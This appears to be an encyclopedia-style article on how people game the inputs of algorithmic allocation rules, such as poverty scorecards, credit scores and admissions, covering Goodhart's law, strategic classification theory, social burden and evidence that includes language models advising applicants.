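# People gaming the inputs of algorithmic allocation systems

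## Allocation rules and the inputs people can change

Many governments, lenders, utilities and hospitals use an *allocation rule* to choose who gets scarce things such as cash benefits, loans, cheap electricity and donor organs. An allocation rule is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a person into a decision. Each fact that the rule uses is an *input*, called a *feature* in machine learning. Inputs include meter readings, survey answers and credit card balances, and people can change all of these, some more easily than others. *Gaming* means changing an input to get a better decision without changing the thing that the input stands for.

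In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky complained that most discussion of automated decisions assumes people accept whatever score they get. But applicants talk to their neighbours, notice who got the money, and adjust their behaviour.

### From a household to a decision

Suppose a government wants to pay a monthly benefit to poor households. An interviewer visits each applicant and records four things. A thatched roof counts for 0 points, a metal roof for 10 and a concrete roof for 20. An adult who finished secondary school adds 15 points, a refrigerator 10 and a motorbike 15. A higher total score stands for a more comfortable life. The government pays every household that scores below 30, the *threshold* at which the decision changes. A family with a metal roof, one secondary-school graduate, no refrigerator and no motorbike scores 25 and gets the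 benefit. With a refrigerator, the same family would score 35 and get nothing.

The numbers are invented, but real scorecards look much like this. Economists call them *proxy means tests*, and according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use them to direct social programmes. *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017) describes the usual method. Statisticians start from a national household survey, pick 10 to 30 questions that help predict whether a household is poor, fit a model, convert the model into points, and test the result on households they left out of the fitting. Typical questions are what the roof is made of and whether every child between 6 and 12 goes to school.

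The government records the roof instead of asking about income because, where most people work informally, there are few payslips or tax returns to check. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes reliable income data as "typically not available and costly to procure". The roof is a *proxy*, an input that stands in for something nobody can see directly.

Rich countries need proxies as well. Bambauer and Zarsky call the quality a decision-maker cares about the *key characteristic*, and they argue that it can never be observed directly. A lender cares whether a borrower will repay, which lies in the future. Courts judge even a drunk driver's impairment by a proxy, the proportion of alcohol in breath or blood.

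The only alternative Bambauer and Zarsky see is to pool everyone and use a lottery or a queue. A lottery gives nobody an input worth changing, but it ignores need. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) reports that, in data from Burkina Faso and Indonesia, picking households at random would give 80 and 70 per cent of the places, respectively, to households that were not poor. Every statistical method in the comparison did better on average.

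A proxy that works well in a survey can fail once it is used to allocate benefits. In the original survey, families had no money at stake when they said whether they owned a refrigerator. Once a benefit depends on the answer, some families have a reason to go without a refrigerator or to say they don't own one. Reported refrigerator ownership then becomes a weaker measure of comfort, even though nobody has become richer or poorer. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success in class. Books are cheap, so parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody will read.

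Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that how badly a proxy fails depends on how loosely it is tied to what the decision-maker wants to know and how easily people can alter it. Leaving a motorbike at a cousin's house for the afternoon is much easier than replacing a concrete roof with thatch, which is expensive and unpleasant.

### Three warnings from the 1970s

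The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made it in July 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Britain had changed its approach to managing money in 1971, and the experience since then had been "troublesome and at times unhappy" (Goodhart 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*). Central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by steering whichever measure of the money supply had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, often worst for the measure a country had chosen. Goodhart's law is that a pattern noticed in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

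In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled the remark behind the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hennessy and Goodhart's *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) applied the law to scoring models like those lenders use, assuming that people can alter their inputs at a cost. Under that assumption, applicants have the most to gain from altering the inputs that carry the most weight.

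Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade. According to Campbell's law, the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to track. Most of his examples involved institutions. Police departments under pressure to raise their share of solved crimes delayed recording complaints until they had solved the crimes, and burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to a string of old burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the test.

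In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the forecasting models that economists used to compare policies. Their equations summarised people's past behaviour, but that behaviour was a response to the policies of the time, so a new policy changes both the behaviour and the equations. Lucas gave the example of an openly temporary surcharge on income tax. Households that know it will end have little reason to cut their spending in step with their take-home pay. They therefore spend a larger share of that pay, and a forecast based on the old share is immediately wrong.

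Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the Lucas critique overlap, and writers often treat them as one idea, but they differ in ways that matter for allocating benefits or loans. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb from experience, with no theory behind it. Unlike Lucas's critique, it also covers the authorities who set a target. Goodhart pointed out that they want to show they have met it, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others. Campbell was concerned with harm to the activity itself, as when the Texarkana pupils lost teaching time as well as a meaningful test result. Lucas's critique follows from an argument about how people make decisions, so it comes with a remedy, which is to build people's likely reactions into the forecasting model. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, judged Goodhart the more pessimistic of the two because Lucas left forecasters this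 option. Strategic classification, the theory of choosing a decision rule when people will change their inputs in response to it, uses the same remedy.

### Lying, rearranging, and really changing

The family with 35 points, which misses the benefit because of its refrigerator, could tell the interviewer that it has none. That is *misreporting*, which is gaming by a false statement or a falsified record. The family could also move the refrigerator to a neighbour's house on the morning of the visit and answer every question truthfully. This too is gaming, because the family is no poorer afterwards. Hardt and colleagues use the word only for methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules", which would exclude the lie. The broader meaning is more useful for allocation rules, since lying about the refrigerator and moving it both lead to the same wrong entry on the form.

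The other possibility is *improvement*, which means changing an input by changing what it stands for. A borrower who pays off a debt lowers the balance on file and also becomes a safer person to lend to, which is good for the lender. The term fits poverty benefits badly, because there the real change that brings a better decision is becoming poorer, for instance by turning down paid work, and no government wants to encourage that. Gaming some inputs also does harm. If a scorecard counts school attendance as a sign of comfort, a parent can make the household look poorer by keeping a child at home. This is gaming because the family's income stays the same, but the child still misses school.

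The line between gaming and real change can be hard to find. Suppose a family that scores 25 has saved enough for a refrigerator, hears that interviewers will come in March, and puts off the purchase until April. It doesn't lie or hide anything. If the score is meant to measure what a household can afford, the family has gamed the rule, because it could afford the same things in March as in April. If the score is meant to measure how people live, the answer is less clear, because the family did go without a refrigerator for some weeks, while food spoiled and someone walked to the market every day.

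Whether delaying a purchase counts as gaming should depend on what the designers set out to predict. Proxy means tests predict consumption, according to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025), and a few weeks without a refrigerator hardly change a household's consumption over a year. "Gaming" therefore seems a reasonable description of a short delay. It seems less accurate when a family goes without a refrigerator for five years because interviewers keep coming back, since by then the rule has caused real hardship.

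Whether a delay counts as gaming depends on its motive, which an interviewer cannot observe. One family may wait until April to buy a refrigerator in order to get a better decision, while the family next door waits because the price was too high in March. The interviewer finds no refrigerator in either kitchen and records the same answer for both. An agency can prove misreporting by finding the refrigerator, but to prove a strategic delay it would have to prove what the family was thinking. Any penalty for delay would eventually fall on families who waited for other reasons.

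People other than applicants also change inputs. An *intermediary* supplies or changes inputs on another person's behalf, as when an interviewer leaves out a friend's refrigerator, a doctor describes a patient as sicker than the tests suggest, or a credit-repair firm disputes entries on a client's file. *From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) discusses gaming as a service that one party can provide to another, whereas technology companies tend to describe it as a threat. The system's own officials may also change inputs for reasons of their own. A district manager who must enrol 500 households by December, and has found 430, has a motive to lower scores that are just above the threshold, even if no applicant asks for it.

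Who handles the input also affects how much gaming to expect. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game far fewer systems than officials and companies claim, because applicants can rarely falsify the data directly and must change their actual behaviour, which is often burdensome. Their argument is persuasive for records that a bank or card company keeps, but much less so for a household interview, where the applicant supplies much of the data.

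### Two ways to be wrong

An allocation rule makes an *inclusion error* when it gives the benefit to someone who does not qualify, and an *exclusion error* when it refuses someone who does. Researchers usually report these errors as rates. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, uses the standard ratios. The exclusion error rate is the share of all poor households that the rule leaves out, and the inclusion error rate is the share of all selected households that are not poor. Calculating either rate requires an independent way to determine who is poor. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* relied on the choices of local communities, while other researchers use measured consumption.

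Suppose that 1,000 households apply for the invented benefit, 200 of them are poor, and the government pays 200, of whom 120 are poor. It misses 80 of the 200 poor households, and 80 of its 200 payments go to households that are not poor, so the exclusion and inclusion error rates are both 40 per cent. Then 20 more households that are not poor game their way in. If the government pays them as well, 100 of its 220 payments go to households that are not poor, and the inclusion error rate rises to about 45 per cent. If the budget is fixed, the government has to lower the threshold until 200 households remain. Both error rates rise to 45 per cent if half of the 20 households it drops are poor, and ten poor households lose the benefit because other households gamed the rule.

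Proxy means tests can make large errors even when nobody games them. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* cites a 2018 study of nine African countries in which basic tests had average error rates of about 37 per cent for inclusion and about 72 per cent for exclusion. The tests missed most of the poor because roofs and schooling predict consumption only roughly.

Some people who game an allocation rule need the benefit it would deny them, which matters for how we judge them. Suppose a benefit goes to households that score below 30. A widow who often goes without meals scores 20 for a concrete roof, built in better years, and 10 for an old refrigerator, so the government refuses her. Before the next interview she lends the refrigerator to her sister, scores 20, and gets the benefit. Cofone and Strandburg count such gaming as socially beneficial because it corrects the rule's mistake,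 in this case an exclusion error. Bambauer and Zarsky add that gaming gives people some control over the measures used to judge them, and they regard that control as valuable in itself.

The widow's case does not excuse gaming in general. A well-off neighbour can lend out a refrigerator just as easily, while a poor neighbour without a sister nearby, or without anyone to explain how the points work, remains wrongly excluded. Whether gaming removes more errors than it adds depends on who does it, which cannot be determined from the rule alone.

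Bambauer and Zarsky list several ways designers can counter gaming: hide the rule, collect more data, make the model more complex, change it often, or rely on inputs that people cannot easily alter. Each can hurt the widow. Her roof is the hardest of her inputs to alter, but it is also the one that misrepresents her, so giving it more weight would reduce gaming and move her further from qualifying. Collecting more data would mean more visits and questions for everyone. If the government hid the points, she could not find out why it had refused her. Hardt and colleagues also consider secrecy unreliable, since information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Lucas ended the 1976 critique by saying that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". Lenders, power companies, transplant authorities and benefit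 offices all face the practical problem of planning for gaming without punishing honest people or hiding the rule from them.

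## Strategic classification: a model of applicants who respond to the rule

Strategic classification applies Lucas's advice about forecasting models to allocation rules. It treats each decision as a game in which the decision-maker first announces a rule and applicants then change their inputs to suit it.

The approach has roots in computer security. Spammers keep rewriting their messages to get past filters, and early researchers modelled this as a contest in which one side's gain was always the other's loss. That model doesn't fit school admissions, where the school and a good pupil both gain when the pupil gets a place. Hardt and colleagues name a 2011 paper by Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer as the work closest to their own. In their model, the filter's designer commits to a rule before the spammer responds, an order of play that economists call a Stackelberg competition. Hardt and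 colleagues kept this order and applied it to decisions about people.

### One round of the game

The decision-maker knows how inputs are spread across the population, which people qualify, and what it costs to turn one set of inputs into another. The decision-maker publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. A person whose inputs are *x* can present any inputs *x′* at a cost *c(x, x′)*, and chooses the *x′* that maximizes *f(x′) − c(x, x′)*, called the person's *best response*. The decision-maker then applies the rule to the new inputs. The measure of success is the share of people for whom the decision matches whether they qualified with their original inputs.

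Success depends on the original inputs, so moving from *x* to *x′* never makes anyone more qualified. The model therefore covers gaming but not improvement. The *gaming cost* *c* can be money, effort, risk or discomfort.

Because the rule only accepts or refuses, an applicant's best response is easy to work out. People whom the rule already accepts change nothing. People whom it refuses find the easiest change to their inputs that would get them accepted, and make it if acceptance is worth more to them than avoiding the trouble. For example, the family with 35 points on the invented scorecard needs a score below 30. If the benefit is worth $400 to them and avoiding the trouble and worry of hiding the refrigerator is worth $20, they hide it. They don't also replace the metal roof with thatch, because an even lower score would gain them nothing more. If people behave this way, an agency should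 see *bunching*, an unusually large number of cases just on the favourable side of the threshold.

### Pricing the inputs

How well any rule can do in this game depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues proved their main result for what they call *separable* costs. In the simplest case, the cost function assigns a number to each set of inputs, and the cost of moving to a new set is the increase in that number, or zero if the number falls. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books, and a family that goes from 100 to 50 pays nothing. The general formula is *c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}*, where *c₁* and *c₂* can be almost any two functions, as long as everyone has at least one free option.

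For separable costs, they gave an algorithm that learns a rule from a sample of people whose true status the decision-maker knows. With high probability, the rule's accuracy after gaming is as close as the decision-maker likes to the best any rule could achieve. Getting closer takes a larger sample and more computing time, but both grow at a manageable rate.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose a school publishes a complicated admission rule. One of the sets of inputs it accepts must be the cheapest, and any pupil who can afford to get in can afford that set. Which pupils get in therefore depends only on that set's price. The school would admit the same pupils with a simpler rule that accepts anyone whose inputs cost at least that much. It can choose the price by trying each option on its sample and counting the mistakes. The published price has to be higher than the level the school wants,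 by the amount that pupils will pay to get in.

In the simple rule, the weight of each input depends on how hard it is to change, and its power to predict success affects only the school's threshold. An input that anyone can change without effort or expense gets no weight, however well it predicted success in the original data. In this model, the best policy is the one Bambauer and Zarsky suggest, which is to rely on inputs that people cannot easily alter. But the theorem compares a rule only with other rules that face the same gaming, so even the best rule will select applicants poorly if the inputs that are hard to change do little to predict who qualifies.

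Costs are often not separable. A family that wants to appear not to own a refrigerator might sell it, lend it or lie about it, each at its own cost. The researchers extended their algorithm to cases like this, in which people take the least costly of several separable routes, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of routes. For costs that behave like distances, where going from A to B costs the same as going back, they proved that finding a rule close to the best is NP-hard, even when the decision-maker knows exactly who qualifies. No fast method can therefore work in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes the search for the overall best rule as computationally intractable.

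This matters less for small scorecards. The invented scorecard has three kinds of roof and three yes-or-no questions, so it can describe only 24 kinds of household. There are about 17 million possible rules for which kinds to accept, and a computer can check them all. With 30 yes-or-no questions, there would be about a billion kinds of household, and a computer could not check every rule.

Hardt and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 7,076 user tips, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for reviewing places. They roughly estimated how hard it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 inputs. They rated adding words to a message as easy and removing a web link as hard, because the link was the purpose of the message. They then simulated the spammers' responses, deliberately using different estimates from the ones they had given the algorithm. The algorithm beat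 a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. This is good evidence that the method tolerates moderate errors in the estimates. But the simulated spammers chose their best response, as the algorithm assumes, so the test could not show whether real spammers do.

### A threshold at 50 or at 70

An example shows what a decision-maker gains by planning for gaming, and who is worse off as a result. Suppose that applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that people with a true score of 50 or more qualify. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, and raising a score by *d* points costs *d*/20. Nobody will raise their score by more than 20 points, because doing so would cost more than acceptance is worth.

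If the agency sets the threshold at 50 and people respond, everyone from 30 up gets in. That is 70 per cent of applicants, made up of 50 per cent who qualify and 20 per cent who don't. If the agency moves the threshold to 70, only people who start at 50 or above can reach it, so every decision is right. But people between 50 and 70, a fifth of all applicants, now have to raise their scores to get in, even though they already qualified. Doing so uses up half of what acceptance is worth to them on average, ranging from almost nothing for a person at 69 to 95 per cent for a person at 51.

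Applicants spend the same total on gaming under both thresholds, and those who game spend half the value of acceptance on average. The people who game are the unqualified ones between 30 and 50 when the threshold is 50, but they are all qualified when it is 70. The stricter rule makes gaming pointless for the unqualified, but a large group of qualified people now have to game to be accepted.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this cost the *social burden* of a rule. It is the average, over all qualified people, of the smallest cost that would get each person accepted, which is zero for anyone already above the threshold. In the example, two-fifths of the qualified people have an average cost of 0.5 and the rest have none, so the threshold of 70 has a social burden of 0.2.

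| Threshold | Lowest true score that gets in | Wrong decisions per 100 applicants | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 unqualified people accepted | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 unqualified people accepted | 0.05 |
| 70 | 50 | none | 0.20 |
| 80 | 60 | 10 qualified people refused | 0.45 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general, at least when inputs that make a person more likely to qualify are always harder to reach. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the threshold a decision-maker would choose without gaming also has a higher social burden. Raising the threshold past the most accurate one, as in the table's last row, lowers accuracy and increases the social burden further.

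The sensible choices in the example lie between 50 and 70, and judging by the table, the ends of this range are poor choices. Moving from 50 to 60 removes half of the mistakes for a burden of 0.05. Moving from 60 to 70 removes the other half but adds three times as much burden, because it increases the burden on people who already had to change their inputs and places one on others who didn't. Milli and colleagues similarly recommend an intermediate threshold for aid after natural disasters, because the people in need are the least able to change their inputs, but the organisation also has to avoid wasting supplies on people who game the rule.

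An agency that cannot commit to its rule may also end up in between. If it sets the threshold at 55, the applicants who gather there started between 35 and 55. Only a quarter of them qualify, so the agency will want to turn them away. At 60, half of those at the threshold qualify, and the agency has no reason to turn them away. Every threshold from 60 to 70 is stable in this sense, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Milli and colleagues prefer such thresholds because they burden qualified people less than the strictest choice does. They also cite an earlier argument by Brückner and two co-authors that rules designed for perfect gamers are too strict, because real people do not respond perfectly.

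### When the agency guesses wrong about costs or knowledge

The threshold of 70 works perfectly only because the agency knows that people can climb 20 points. If a point costs twice as much as the agency believes, people can climb only 10, and the threshold shuts out everyone between 50 and 60, a tenth of all applicants, all of them qualified. If a point costs half as much as the agency believes, people can climb 40, and everyone from 30 up gets in again, including 20 unqualified people in every 100 applicants. Qualified people between 50 and 70 still have to raise their scores, though this costs them less than before.

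Agencies rarely have good figures for these costs. A bank can look up what a credit-repair firm charges, but much of the cost of hiding a refrigerator is the fear of getting caught, which varies from family to family. Costs can also differ systematically between groups, in which case a single threshold burdens some groups more than others.

The model also assumes that applicants know the rule, but at first they may not, even if nobody keeps it secret. Milli and colleagues expect people to learn gradually, as self-published romance authors did when they traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues therefore advise starting near the threshold that ignores gaming and raising it slowly towards the strict one. This spares early applicants a burden that would serve no purpose. It also means that a person who scores 55 gets in without any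 burden in the first year, but a few years later has to bear one equal to three-quarters of the value of acceptance, although nothing about that person has changed.

People can also game a rule they have never seen, by copying someone it accepted. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who can see some successful people similar to themselves and change their inputs to resemble them. This is a reasonable plan if the rule treats similar people alike. In this model, each person's best move depends on which successful people they can see, whereas in the original model it depended only on the rule and their own inputs and costs.

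Copying successful applicants is an imprecise way to respond to a rule. If the threshold is 70 and the only successful applicant someone knows scored 85, that person will aim for 85, 15 points more than necessary, or decide that 85 is too far away and give up. Someone who knows no successful applicants has nobody to copy. People in a village seem more likely to learn about a poverty benefit from successful applicants than from a published formula, and this gives an advantage to families with well-connected neighbours.

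### How people respond when they know the rule

Even people who know the rule exactly may not work out the best response. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this in an online survey of 100 people in the United States. Participants advised a family member applying to college, where an AI system would predict the chance of admission. They had ten hours of preparation to divide between a résumé and a cover letter or, in half of the groups, between those two, an interview and a LinkedIn profile. An accurate bar chart showed how much each item counted. The first four hours spent on an item raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 points each, and any further hours by 1 point each.

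When the items counted about equally, participants found a best answer in 21 of 27 cases with two items and 14 of 25 with four. When the items had unequal weights, they did so in only 5 of 24 cases with two items and 1 of 24 with four.

In the unequal case with two items, the best plan was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. The résumé counted for so much that an hour on it at half the rate of progress was still worth more than an hour on the letter at the full rate. On average, participants gave the résumé about two hours too few. With four unequal items, they gave the most important one about four hours too few, and 18 of the 24 wasted time on the LinkedIn profile. People seem to spread their effort more evenly than the weights justify, perhaps because they dislike leaving any item untouched.

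This evidence is useful but covers only part of the model. The participants knew the weights, had a fixed budget and received the same pay whatever they answered, so the study measures how well people calculate when little is at stake. It doesn't test whether they would have tried to game a rule in the first place. The study also had no threshold. A real applicant who spreads their effort badly could score 68 when the threshold is 70, and gain nothing after making most of the effort needed to pass.

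Ebrahimi and colleagues show that when applicants game the rule imperfectly, the agency can make fewer or more mistakes than it would with perfect gamers. It makes fewer if most of the people who fall short are unqualified, and more if most are qualified people trying to clear a threshold that the agency raised to counter gaming. In the example with the threshold at 70, everyone who needs to raise their score and would find it worthwhile is qualified, so every applicant who falls short through a miscalculation is wrongly excluded.

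*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants with three of these departures from calculation, taken from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size (2.25 times as strongly in the model's default setting). They judge their own position roughly, as when a student guesses a mark of "around 70–80". They also overrate small chances of success and underrate large ones. Lv and colleagues distinguish two ways a rule built for rational applicants can then fail. In *over-defence*, the agency guards against gaming that never happens and refuses qualified people who did not game. In *under-defence*, people game more than a rational applicant would, and unqualified people pass the threshold.

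A strict rule can easily cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose that, in the threshold example, only 30 per cent of applicants game the rule, whatever their score, and the rest report the truth. With the threshold at 50, the agency accepts 6 unqualified people in every 100 applicants. With the threshold at 70, it refuses 14 qualified people in every 100, all of whom told the truth. The strict threshold leads to fewer mistakes only if more than half of the applicants game. An agency therefore needs to know how common gaming is, as well as how easy it is, before it raises a threshold.

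Lv and colleagues report that their classifier does much better than one that assumes applicants are rational. When predicting default from records of credit card customers, their classifier was right 82.4 per cent of the time against simulated applicants with biases, compared with 69.5 per cent for the one that assumes rationality. A large improvement is to be expected, because they simulated those applicants using the same theory they had built into their classifier. On census data with fully rational simulated applicants, their classifier did about three percentage points worse than the other.

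Lv and colleagues' test on human choices is more convincing. They used two datasets that Ebrahimi and colleagues had released with a 2025 version of their study, one about hiring and one about medical treatment. Accuracy rose from 68.4 to 79.8 per cent on the hiring data and from 71.9 to 78.3 per cent on the medical data. The average error in predicting how people would change their inputs was about half as large for hiring and a third smaller for medical treatment. Lv and colleagues estimated the strength of the biases from these same datasets, which probably makes their model look somewhat better than it is. Still, the results suggest that people depart from the best response in regular ways that an agency could learn to predict.

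### When a language model does the work

An applicant who games a system has to find out which changes would help and then make them. Language models such as ChatGPT can reduce the effort needed for both.

Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, studied the first kind by simulating 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, using data on hiring, lending, law school, personal income and public assistance. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each applicant should divide effort among the inputs, without showing the models the decision rule. They then assumed that every applicant followed the advice exactly, and compared the results with the best response that the theory predicts.

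On average, the advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical response did, and GPT-5 did better than the theory in two of the five settings. GPT-5 could do better because the theoretical applicants worked from a straight-line estimate of the rule and so did not game it perfectly. The models' advice also spread effort more evenly across inputs and varied more from person to person.

These results weaken the case for relying on applicants' ignorance of the rule to prevent gaming. A model that has never seen a lender's formula can still advise applicants on roughly what lenders look for. The advice also raised applicants' true qualifications by about as much as the theory predicted, because some of the inputs, such as income in the loan data, affect whether a person qualifies. But the researchers assumed which inputs affect qualification and which are cosmetic, and nobody knows how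 closely actual applicants would follow such advice. Xie and colleagues call it an open question how well the standard model fits real behaviour.

In that simulation, applicants still had to spend effort on every change they made. The second saving, which reduces that effort, is the larger threat to some inputs. Three of the four items in Ebrahimi and colleagues' task were a résumé, a cover letter and a LinkedIn profile. A language model can now draft or polish all three in minutes, so applicants can do far more with ten hours of preparation than they could before.

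In the threshold example, the total burden on qualified people rises as the cost of a point falls, because many more of them have to climb. At *d*/20, a threshold of 70 keeps out the unqualified, and the social burden is 0.2. At *d*/40, people can climb 40 points, so the threshold has to rise to 90. Four-fifths of the qualified people then have to climb, and the social burden doubles to 0.4. At *d*/50, the threshold reaches 100, the top of the scale, and the burden is 0.5. Below *d*/50, no threshold can keep out everyone who is unqualified, and at *d*/100 practically anyone can get any score.

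At that point the agency learns nothing from the score and should drop the input, just as the theorem on separable costs gives no weight to an input that people can change for free. For an employer, this would mean ignoring cover letters and relying more on interviews or supervised tests. Qualified applicants would still bear a burden, because these take time and travel. Employers who keep reading the letters will mostly harm people who write their own. A good candidate whose honest letter would score 75 will miss the tightened threshold of 90 and lose to weaker candidates who pasted the job advertisement into a chatbot.

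## Real improvement, gaming and unequal costs

The basic model of strategic classification counts every change an applicant makes as gaming. A school that uses it raises its admissions threshold in response to pupils who learn mathematics for the test, just as it does for pupils who buy the answers. The model also assumes that everyone faces the same costs, so in the model a pupil with a private tutor and a pupil with an evening job can raise their scores equally far.

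### Weights that make studying worthwhile

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) asks when a rule can steer people towards useful effort. In its model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and each activity raises one or more inputs at a known rate. The decision-maker sees the inputs but not the activities.

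Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, which raises both marks, or they can cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Studying is then the slower way to raise either mark, but if each mark counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Even a student who cares only about the grade will therefore study. If the test counts for 80 per cent, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the grade, so that student will cheat. Studying adds the most to the grade as long as the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of it.

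No weights will work if dishonest methods are fast enough. If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, a student can match the gains from an hour of study with 24 minutes of each and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that suitable weights exist whenever no such swap is possible. Let studying add *s₁* points an hour to the test and *s₂* to the homework, while cheating adds *c₁* to the test and copying adds *c₂* to the homework. Suitable weights exist exactly when *s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂* is at least 1. The sum is 4/3 when cheating and copying each add 3 points an hour, and 4/5 when they each add 5.

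The teacher can also use this condition to work out how much supervision is needed. If supervising the test cuts the gain from cheating to 3 points an hour, and copying homework still adds 5, the sum is 16/15. The teacher can then leave the homework unsupervised, as long as the test counts for between 60 and 67 per cent of the grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if some rule that rewards higher inputs can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the inputs can too. An agency can therefore use a weighted sum, which is easier to publish and explain than a more complicated rule.

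The result depends on the decision-maker knowing how fast each activity works and on people dividing their effort perfectly. Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants spread their effort too evenly, and students who did the same would probably cheat somewhat whatever the weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to yes-or-no decisions and to people who are unsure of the rule or of what their effort achieves.

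### Which effort is real

A teacher knows that studying produces knowledge, but a lender or an employer often knows only that a behavior correlates with the outcome they want. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that prefers applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The company's records could look the same whether contributing makes people better engineers or good engineers are just more likely to contribute. In the second case, an applicant who spends every evening on such projects to impress the company becomes no better at the job.

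Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule *f* causes as *I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]*, where *Y* is the quality the decision-maker cares about and *E* is the average over everyone. If *I(f)* is above zero, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

Miller and colleagues then proved that designing a rule with a positive *I(f)* means solving a problem of cause and effect. Suppose a company had a method that always finds such a rule if one exists and otherwise reports failure. The company could use it to test whether contributing to open-source projects causes skill. It would tell the method to assume that applicants can change only their contributions, and ask for a rule that raises skill. If the method found one, contributing would have to cause skill. If it failed, the company could conclude that skill leads people to contribute. Repeating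 this for every pair of linked facts would reveal the direction of every cause, which generally cannot be learned from past records alone. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect. Experiments can settle such questions, but Miller and colleagues think designers who ignore causes are unlikely to succeed.

Suppose a lender notices that applicants with a savings account repay more often, and considers awarding points for having one. Savings may help borrowers repay after a bad month, or organised people may be better at both saving and repaying. The lender could test whether accounts help by offering them to a random half of its borrowers and comparing repayment. This would not show the effect of awarding points, because applicants could open an account with $10 just to get the points, while borrowers in the experiment would have no such incentive. To measure that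 effect, the lender would have to award the points to a random half of new applicants.

Miller and colleagues argue more generally that a rule's effect depends on how hard different responses are for people, as well as on what causes what, so even rewarding an input that causes nothing can encourage improvement. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, but pupils who want a higher mark will learn if learning is the easiest way to get one.

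A borrower with savings may also be no more likely to repay than one without. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) describes two people with the same income, credit card debt and credit limit who each receive a $1,200 government payment. One uses it all to pay down the card, while the other pays off $600 and saves $600. The person who paid off more gets the higher credit score, although both have the same resources and are arguably equally likely to repay a loan. Awarding points for a savings account could reverse their order without giving the lender any new information about either person.

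The definition of improvement is also easy to meet because it uses an average. If 90 people game the system by opening empty accounts and ten start saving and become safer borrowers, *I(f)* is still positive. The lender's predictions may get worse, because the 90 now look safer than they are.

When some of the effort produces real improvement, the best threshold changes. In the earlier threshold example, people qualify at 50 and will climb up to 20 points, so the most accurate threshold is 70 if all of the effort is gaming. Suppose instead that half of each gain is real, so that someone who climbs from 44 to 60 ends with a true score of 52. With the threshold at 60, everyone who climbs started at 40 or above and ends with a true score of 50 or above, so every decision is right. The agency accepts 60 people in every 100 instead of 50, and the social burden falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

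Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, proved a similar result for rules based on a single score. The best threshold lies between the one that ignores people's responses and the one that treats every response as gaming. The paper assumes that a person who changes their inputs becomes as likely to qualify as people who already had those inputs. Under this assumption, someone who opened a savings account last week with $10 would be as safe a borrower as a lifelong saver.

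### Whether to drop an input that people game

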